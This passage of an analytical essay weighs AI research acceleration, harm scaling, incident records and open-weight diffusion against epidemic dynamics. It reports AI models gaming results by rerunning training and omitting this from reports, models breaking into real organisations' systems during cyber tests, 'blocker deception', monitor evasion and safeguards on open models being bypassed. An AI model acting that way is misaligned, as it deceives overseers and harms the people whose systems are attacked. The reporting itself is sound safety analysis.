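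Cotra's larger claim is that the speed-up could compound, since better AI would speed up researchers further. A simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The equation for research output allows this, because in it labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. With compute fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output tenfold. If each idea instead needs a certain number of experiments, however clever the researcher, output stops rising once all the chips are in use. METR's assessment does not settle which assumption is closer to the truth, and Anthropic redacted its details of bottlenecks.

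The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that, because of AI, progress at Anthropic is now 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. (Eighty per cent of a doubling is 2^0.8, which is also about 1.7.) In forecasts they had published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

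They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

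| How Lifland and colleagues made the forecast | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

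The full model includes the effect of AI on its own further development. Several of the simpler methods leave this out and still give dates in 2027 or 2028. Progress at the recent pace would therefore be enough to reach the milestone soon, even if it never sped up, so the forecasts depend less on a particular value of φ.

The five are not independent of one another, since all rely heavily on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times and AI causes 80% of it, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.2, not 1.7. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned that their modelling might contain errors, and could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong. They want the whole industry to pause or slow down substantially, and then an international agreement, because they do not think companies are on track to align such a system.

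### What AI cannot yet do alone

An Epoch AI experiment from a month earlier seems to point the other way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI can carry out a research project from first idea to finished result. They chose a recent method for training language models, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent something as good. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access.

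Neither succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but its approach made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% when it compared results after equal training times and counted only legitimate gains. Sol also seems to have made these gains by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs until a good score came up by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that some of these runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. A company that used such work would have to have people check all of it, which would reduce the time it saves.

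Newer models had probably seen the original paper during training, so Epoch AI could test only whether they could carry out the paper's method, not whether they would invent it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it, but fell short of the published result. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies that reach the same conclusion, and warns that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked results. METR's estimate has a similar limitation because it covers well-specified tasks.

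Still, Epoch AI's test measures something different from METR's assessment. A model that can't complete a project alone may save a researcher weeks by writing code, running experiments and finding faults, while the researcher supplies the ideas and rejects bad results. Epoch AI tested one research problem on a budget that was small for a frontier company, and it considers recent progress exceptionally fast. Its results are good evidence that researchers are still essential, but little evidence of how much faster they now work.

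### Google and OpenAI

Evidence from other companies is more mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and more investment in the organisation, which would mean that investment drove the growth.

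The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview reported by The News International that recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) was a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been using the term loosely, and he has commercial reasons to praise the company's models.

But both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress at its old rate. Progress would then not accelerate, yet switching off the AI would slow research immediately. An epidemic in its early weeks also grows at a constant rate, even though every infection comes from an earlier one. So a steady growth rate doesn't rule out that AI growth feeds itself.

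In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do. Kahn also reported that the company's chief scientist nevertheless hoped for a slowdown.

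OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November 2026. In October, the company's agents completed, without further help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

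These figures show that OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on AI, but they can't be converted directly into a rate of progress. If agents finish half of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the project takes half as long, however many extra days of work the agents do. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of research activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

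Switching off half the copies that do research would therefore probably slow AI progress at all three companies, though nobody has tested this. The best evidence that it would slow progress a great deal comes from Anthropic, which has redacted much of it. The evidence that each doubling takes less time than the last is even weaker, because it covers about a year and the estimate for all developers is only 1.4.

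### Software that copies itself

AI could spread much as a virus does in one case, if a model could copy itself onto other people's computers without permission and each copy could do the same. Removing half of the copies early would roughly halve the number that followed, and a delay in responding would multiply the number of infected machines. Computer worms, which are much simpler programs, have spread this way for decades.

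R would then be the average number of machines each copy spreads to before someone removes it. Defenders could lower R by finding copies sooner or by fixing the weakness that lets them in. A software update could fix many machines at once, far faster than a health service can vaccinate people. But software can also spread in seconds, and a capable model might try another route when one is closed.

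The most capable models need several expensive chips for each copy, so they would have fewer places to spread than an ordinary computer worm. Copying also creates more running copies without making any of them more capable. An outbreak could do great damage while AI research continued at its usual pace, and stopping the outbreak would not slow that research.

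## Whether harm rises with capability

Harm can grow without any gain in capability, as in an outbreak of self-copying software. It can also stay level or fall while models become far more capable. COVID-19 deaths followed infections at a fairly steady rate, so harm could not diverge much from the spread of the virus.

### Why AI has no fatality rate

For deliberate misuse of AI, the total harm is roughly

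harm = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The number of attempts depends on how many people want to do damage and can get a model that will help them. Their chance of success depends on the model's capability, their own skill, and how well the target defends itself. The damage depends on what is exposed, since the same flaw matters more in a hospital's records system than in a video game. A better model can raise all three, but it can also lower the chance of success if the hospital uses it to find and repair the flaw first.

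For accidents, the formula uses the number of tasks people hand over to AI instead of the number of attempts, and the chance of a serious mistake instead of the chance of success. Better models often make fewer mistakes, but people also trust them with more tasks.

Harm can change even when capability does not. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants of an OpenAI model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The variants had the same underlying abilities but different safeguards. An early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening when the separate filters for biological content were switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused these requests from the start.

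Capability also rises unevenly, so a general index of it is a poor guide to any one kind of harm. SecureBio found mixed changes in the model's biological abilities and no distinct step up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that scores on some of OpenAI's biological tests fell slightly. But OpenAI rated the same model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its level above "High".

### Four ways that harm could follow capability

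Suppose that capability starts at 1 and doubles every six months, which is close to the long-run growth rate of time horizons. The table shows the harm per year, in arbitrary units, under four assumptions. The first is that harm rises in proportion to capability. The second is that there is no harm until capability reaches 100, and 1,000 units a year after that. The third is that defences also improve, doubling in strength every year. The fourth is that harm lags capability by two years, because people take that long to put new models to use.

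| Years from now | Capability | In proportion | Above a threshold | Offset by defences | After a lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 1,000 | 16 | 16 |

If harm is proportional to capability, the lesson of March 2020 about delay applies to AI almost unchanged. A government that halts development after two years instead of one leaves people with 16 units of harm a year instead of 4, for as long as the models developed by then stay in use.

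If harm begins only when capability passes a threshold of 100, that same year of delay adds no harm. Waiting from year three to year four lets all of the harm happen, because capability passes 100 about four months into that year. Thresholds like this can arise even when capability improves smoothly. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. Someone with a 50% chance of success at each step completes the project about one time in a thousand. At 80% they complete it about one time in nine, and at 95% about three times in five.

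Defences reduce harm both before and after a halt. In the table, harm is capability divided by the strength of the defences, so a year's delay doubles the harm instead of quadrupling it. If capability then stops rising and defences keep improving, the harm halves every year, much as infections fell under lockdown. If defences doubled as often as capability, the harm would hold steady, and a year's delay would add another year of harm at the same level. This assumes that hospitals and power companies install the defences, which many are slow to do.

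A lag is the most deceptive of the four. People in year two see 1 unit of harm, but the models that already exist will cause 16 once everyone uses them. Harm keeps rising until year four even if a government halts development in year two. But the lag also gives the government two years to regulate how hospitals or banks use the new models, an option it never had with the virus.

### What a quiet record can hide

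In the threshold column, the first four entries a government sees are zero. At year two, the threshold is 16 months away, though it sounds further off because capability is only 16% of the dangerous level. At year three, the threshold is four months away and there has still been no harm. Nobody would know in advance that the threshold was at 100, because the record would look the same if it were at 100,000 or if there were no threshold.

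Years without harm are some evidence about the risk. Suppose the government starts by thinking there is a 50% chance of no threshold in the next ten doublings, and a 5% chance that each doubling will cross one. After six doublings without harm, the chance that a threshold lies ahead in the ten has fallen from 50% to 29%, so the government is right to be less worried overall. But the chance that the next doubling will cross one has risen from 5% to 7%.

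UK COVID-19 cases were already doubling every few days in February 2020, and anyone could work this out from the counts. People who cite that month sometimes treat an absence of visible AI harm as ominous, because the pandemic also seemed quiet just before it surged. But nobody can calculate a doubling time from a row of zeros. Anyone arguing that harm is compounding out of sight needs a reason to think so, such as a measurable lag or a dangerous task that models are visibly getting closer to completing.

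### Counting incidents

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news. Their totals rise when more people use AI, when journalists take an interest or when a law requires companies to report. They miss frauds that victims never trace to AI, and harms so routine that newspapers have stopped covering them. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, points out that its cars have more collisions as they drive more miles, even if each mile is becoming safer, so crashes should be counted per mile. Hardly any other kind of AI harm has a comparable measure of use from which to calculate a rate.

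AI companies can see misuse that newspapers don't report. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyber operations, influence operations, fraud and biological misuse. It can't cover misuse that Anthropic didn't notice or that involved only other companies' models. The number of cases would rise if misuse became more common, but also if Anthropic got better at detecting it.

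Such records are better for showing that something can happen at all. In November 2025, Fortune reported that Anthropic had stopped what the company called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). This case shows that attackers had found a use for AI agents, but one case is not enough to estimate a growth rate, and earlier attacks may have gone undocumented.

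### Intrusions during cybersecurity tests

The best-documented harm caused by AI systems themselves, rather than by their users, happened by accident during safety testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and a much fuller analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

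Before releasing a model, Anthropic gives it exercises in which it must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In some exercises built by an outside partner, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Four models attacked outside systems during runs of 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

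Anthropic first concluded that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise, because they kept writing this in their reasoning. It later withdrew that explanation as too generous. When its researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model of about the same capability stopped its attack once it realised the systems were real, though it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed, without checking, that it was part of the exercise.

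Models of similar capability behaved differently in similar situations, and newer ones have behaved better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic treats the lower figure with caution. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly in this case, that their environment was a simulation.

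Even if the improvement is real, growth in the number of copies at work can cancel it. The rate fell by a factor of 2.7. If the number of copies doubles every 3.6 months, and dangerous situations arise in the same share of their tasks, the number of harmful actions returns to its earlier level in five months. The second assumption may be too pessimistic, because the models had instructions to attack something and were running without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also found no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between copies.

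However, a configuration mistake does not explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. The Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

In Anthropic's tests of its safeguards against the three main cases, the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and a system that checks its coding agent's actions would have blocked two. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too. Such monitors can become less effective as models become more convincing.

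The search for these cases also shows how little a clean record can mean. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and missed the earliest incident, which dated from January 2026. It found that incident only in August, then extended the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. None of its pre-release tests had revealed behaviour this severe, because none had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution.

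### Novices in a laboratory

Every step of a cyberattack can happen on a computer, where a model can act on its own, but making a virus requires manual work. The main worry about biology is that AI will help untrained people do what only specialists can do now. Models have scored above experts on written virology tests for some time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that few studies had tested whether such scores lead to better work in a physical laboratory, citing works that include the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

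Their own trial is the largest public test of this. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants were asked to complete tasks that used a harmless virus and together modeled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

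| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no visible difference to the main outcome. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, which blocked participants even if they did well on other tasks. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

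The trial found signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a doubling. Only nine people completed the core tasks, which limited the precision of the estimate.

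Before a threshold, the ten-step calculation would lead us to expect progress through the early steps with no gain at the end. We would see the same pattern if AI helped with the easy parts and never with the hard ones. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to repeat the trial with newer models and see whether they help with the DNA assembly task. Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so the result doesn't establish what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

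Tests on a computer are quicker to repeat than lab experiments, but they leave out the hardest part, which is the hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people without a science or engineering background for two months of written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience for longer tasks on a computer. This design can measure whether AI helps novices find and use knowledge, but it can't detect practical mistakes such as contaminating a cell culture.

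### Systems that improve and do less harm

Harm can fall because AI has improved, but none of the four columns in the table allows for this. Driverless cars are the clearest example. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

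Waymo produced these figures itself, and it adjusted the human rate upward to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an overall crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

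The data cover a limited kind of driving. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Fortune reported that California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure. Nobody was hurt, but the episode shows that because all the cars run the same software, many may mishandle the same situation on the same day. Crash records from city streets are poor evidence about such shared failures, to which human drivers are less prone.

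Delaying driverless cars can cause harm rather than prevent it. The cars drove roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If people would otherwise have driven those miles, a three-month ban would have led to about 150 more injury crashes. This comparison works because each driverless mile replaces a mile of human driving, whose danger is known, but a model that can write computer viruses doesn't replace anything comparable.

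OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra are more mixed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI had already found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do things like make unauthorised transactions or lose data. But in two tests, the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product reduce it substantially.

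An unreported obstacle sounds trivial next to a lost database. It matters because people rely on the model's own report to find its mistakes. Suppose an old model makes 100 serious mistakes and its users catch 90 of them, which leaves 10. A new one makes only 60, but its users catch 45, which leaves 15. The new model is better behaved and does more harm. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.)

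The tests may also be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that tests will become more misleading as models improve, while people give the models more demanding tasks, so safety is falling behind if scores stay level. He may be right, but scores would also stay level if alignment methods were just keeping up.

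### From ability to jobs

The main harm Shumer's essay discusses is job loss, and researchers have measured how well AI does work that people were paid for. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

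That is a sixteenfold increase in thirteen months, and employment has not changed on anything like that scale. Unemployment was still below 5% when Thompson discussed the subject in 2026. This does not quite rule out job losses rising in proportion to ability. If AI had displaced one worker in 10,000 by October 2025, sixteen times as many would be 0.16% of workers, too few to stand out in national unemployment figures. A freelancer who loses half of her commissions but keeps working also isn't counted as unemployed.

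The cost of checking AI's work may be another reason for the gap. Suppose a client can pay a freelancer $1,000, or try AI first for $200, most of which covers the time needed to check the result. If the AI fails, the client still pays the freelancer. With a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first costs $1,175 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 21% it costs $990, a saving of only $10, and at 41.3% it costs $787. In this example, AI's success rate could rise eightfold with almost no effect on freelancers, but the next doubling would give every client a reason to try AI first.

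Clients would still need a freelancer for more than half of their projects, and they might commission more projects if each were cheaper. They would also have to hear about the new model, trust it and learn how to check its output. Because of these delays, unemployment figures from autumn 2026 mostly reflect models that clients had already learned to use, even though the best model available at the time succeeded about twice as often as its nearest rivals.

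## How the spread of capable AI limits later control

While customers are still finding out what a new model can do, other developers learn to build equally good ones, and some publish theirs for anyone to download. A government that waits until the effects are clear may then have to regulate hundreds of organisations instead of five.

Health officials had a similar problem with contact tracing. A tracer calls each infected person, asks whom they have met and tells those contacts to stay at home. If every patient names ten contacts, 50 new cases a day mean 500 calls, which a small team can manage. If infections double every three days, the same team has to make nearly 13,000 calls a day two weeks later. Some of the contacts it misses infect others, so it falls further behind.

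Tracing only has to help bring R below 1, though, so it can miss some cases. Control of AI may have to be much stricter where one careless or malicious user could do enormous damage. Suppose that each organisation with a dangerous model has a 99% chance of keeping it safe, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them succeed is 95% with five organisations, 37% with 100 and 5% with 300. For harms such as fraud, a few failures matter less, because rules that most people obey still prevent most of the damage.

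### Routes by which capability spreads

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips improve and developers find more efficient methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of this. The access effect lets developers with smaller budgets reach a capability that only the richest could afford before. The performance effect lets every developer, including the richest, get a better model for the same money. As a result, the leading developer has a considerably better model by the time a mid-sized company reaches a given capability.

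Later developers also avoid paying for the leader's failed experiments, especially if the leader publishes its methods. Sometimes seeing what a model can do is enough for others to build a similar one. OpenAI did not reveal how it had trained o1, its first reasoning model, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later. Governments could stop companies from publishing new methods, but researchers would still know the ones already published.

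A developer can also copy part of a rival's work by distillation, which means sending the rival's model a great many questions and training its own model to give the same answers. The rival can block suspicious accounts, but it can't recover answers it has already sent. People disagree about how much distillation contributes. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that it explains at most a small part of the strength of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, blocking distillation would slow such companies only a little.

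A trained model is a file, so a thief gets the whole model at once. The theft may add only one holder, since the thief has reason to keep something so valuable private. Police might seize the thief's servers, but they could never be sure they had found every copy.

Open-weight release adds far more holders than any of these. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that when a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses all these options for that model. A later law could make websites take down their copies, but it could not reach copies on private machines.

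A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can often train the refusals away. Anthropic researchers tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this comparison. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models, and it responded to refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro by asking again.

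Each week of delay in March 2020 multiplied the epidemic's toll by two to five. A government that wants to examine an AI model, however, loses almost nothing by starting a week later if it finishes before the weights are released. After that, its findings come too late to affect the decision to release them.

Stopping one release helps only until someone else publishes a comparable model. By December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one, so an American ban on open release would not have made the best model available to download any less capable.

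### How far open-weight models trail

Hospitals and banks can use the gap between closed and open-weight models to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated the gap at about three months as of 3 December 2026. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index of AI progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest model, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

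The gap between open-weight and closed models looks larger in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry compared models on the Cyber ECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored at the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Most other estimates fall between these two, and one is higher than both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from METR's time horizons, and *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

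| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Time horizons | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
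| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ECI | 6–7 months |

Some of the variation comes from what is being measured. Epoch AI built the Cyber ECI from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model turns a software flaw into a working attack. Closed models improved sharply at this in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and open models needed time to catch up.

The two headline figures also describe different models. Barry's analysis came out before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds the two models about equal on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so the gap on that test is about five months. Neither model completed the hardest network.

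The lag between closed and open models also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The figure rose to 93 only because 29 more days passed without a better open model, and it will keep growing by a day each day until the next major release cuts it. The lag at release is more useful for someone preparing defences, because it is the time during which only closed models had the capability. Raschka found that it was roughly two to six months for several flagship models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so if the pattern holds, anyone will be able to download an equivalent model some time between January and May 2027.

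Raschka's method can also make the lag look too short, because closed models improve in steps. Suppose the best closed model scores 300 from March and 340 from September. An open model that scores 301 in October counts as one month behind, although it barely beats the March score. The method puts Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, 71 days behind, because it dates that model's level to the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May. But the research firm SemiAnalysis finds that open models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after that launch.

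Public benchmarks probably also overstate how capable open models are, since developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Every estimate in the table compares only released models, but the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released, so their real lead is longer.

Open models have trailed closed ones in general capability by a fairly steady margin. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a fall in the lag from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, and thinks it has broadly held since. A steady lag means that open models improve as fast as closed ones, so each new ability of the leading models becomes publicly available after a few months.

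### What a fixed capability costs

Someone who has a model's weights must still be able to afford to run it, but the price of running models has fallen very fast. Epoch AI compared the prices of models that reached the same score on each of six benchmarks. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. The steepest falls were the most recent at the time, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

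A later estimate is near the bottom of that range. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this to a $50,000 car that costs $296 two years later. The earlier analysis used the price per million tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the price per token can fall much faster than the cost of an answer. Roodman and Bye give costs per question, which are closer to what a user pays.

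In AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents on the tasks that both models solved every time, which would make the same work much cheaper for an attacker. Many smaller models also run on home computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year or less. Cloud companies can refuse customers who want to run a dangerous model on rented chips, but after about a year some of those customers may no longer need to rent chips.

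Training a model costs more than running it, and fewer organisations can pay for it. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost $333 million after one year, $111 million after two and $37 million after three. Better chips might account for part of this fall. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 chip, an average gain of roughly 1.5-fold a year. Training methods would then have to become twice as efficient each year to account for the rest.

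The number of developers who can afford $37 million depends on how budgets are distributed. The table starts with five developers who can each spend $1 billion and gives three invented distributions for the rest.

| Years from now | Training cost | About 3 times as many developers for each tenfold smaller budget | 10 times as many for each tenfold smaller budget | 200 others with $50 million each |
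|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | $333 million | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | $111 million | 15 | 45 | 5 |
| 3 | $37 million | 26 | 135 | 205 |
| 4 | $12 million | 45 | 405 | 205 |

In the two middle columns, the number of developers with a budget of at least B is proportional to B^(−α), with α equal to 0.5 and 1. Each threefold fall in cost so multiplies the number of developers who can afford the capability by 3^α. When α is 1, that number doubles every seven and a half months. This growth is exponential even though no developer creates another. In the last column, the number stays the same for more than two and a half years, and then 200 developers reach the capability at once. A regulator who knew the developers' budgets could predict that date, but counting the developers who already had the capability would give no warning.

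The table leaves out growth in budgets, which would bring the dates forward, and the fact that most organisations with $37 million would spend it on other things. It also assumes that nobody publishes the model. If someone releases comparable weights within six months, others don't have to wait three years for training to get cheap, so falling training costs matter most for capabilities that every leading developer has agreed, or been told, to keep closed.

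### Rules with a fixed compute threshold

The EU and California both decide which AI models to regulate by counting the operations that a developer uses in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, applies to models above 10^26. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

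Data from Epoch AI show how quickly the link between compute and capability loosens.

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than GPT-4, yet it is below the EU's threshold while GPT-4 is above it. Kimi K2.5 also slightly outscores xAI's Grok 4, which is above both the EU's and California's thresholds, with less than an eightieth of the compute. Epoch AI calls its estimate of Grok 4's compute speculative, but even if it were five times too high, Grok 4 would be at California's threshold and Kimi K2.5 well below it.

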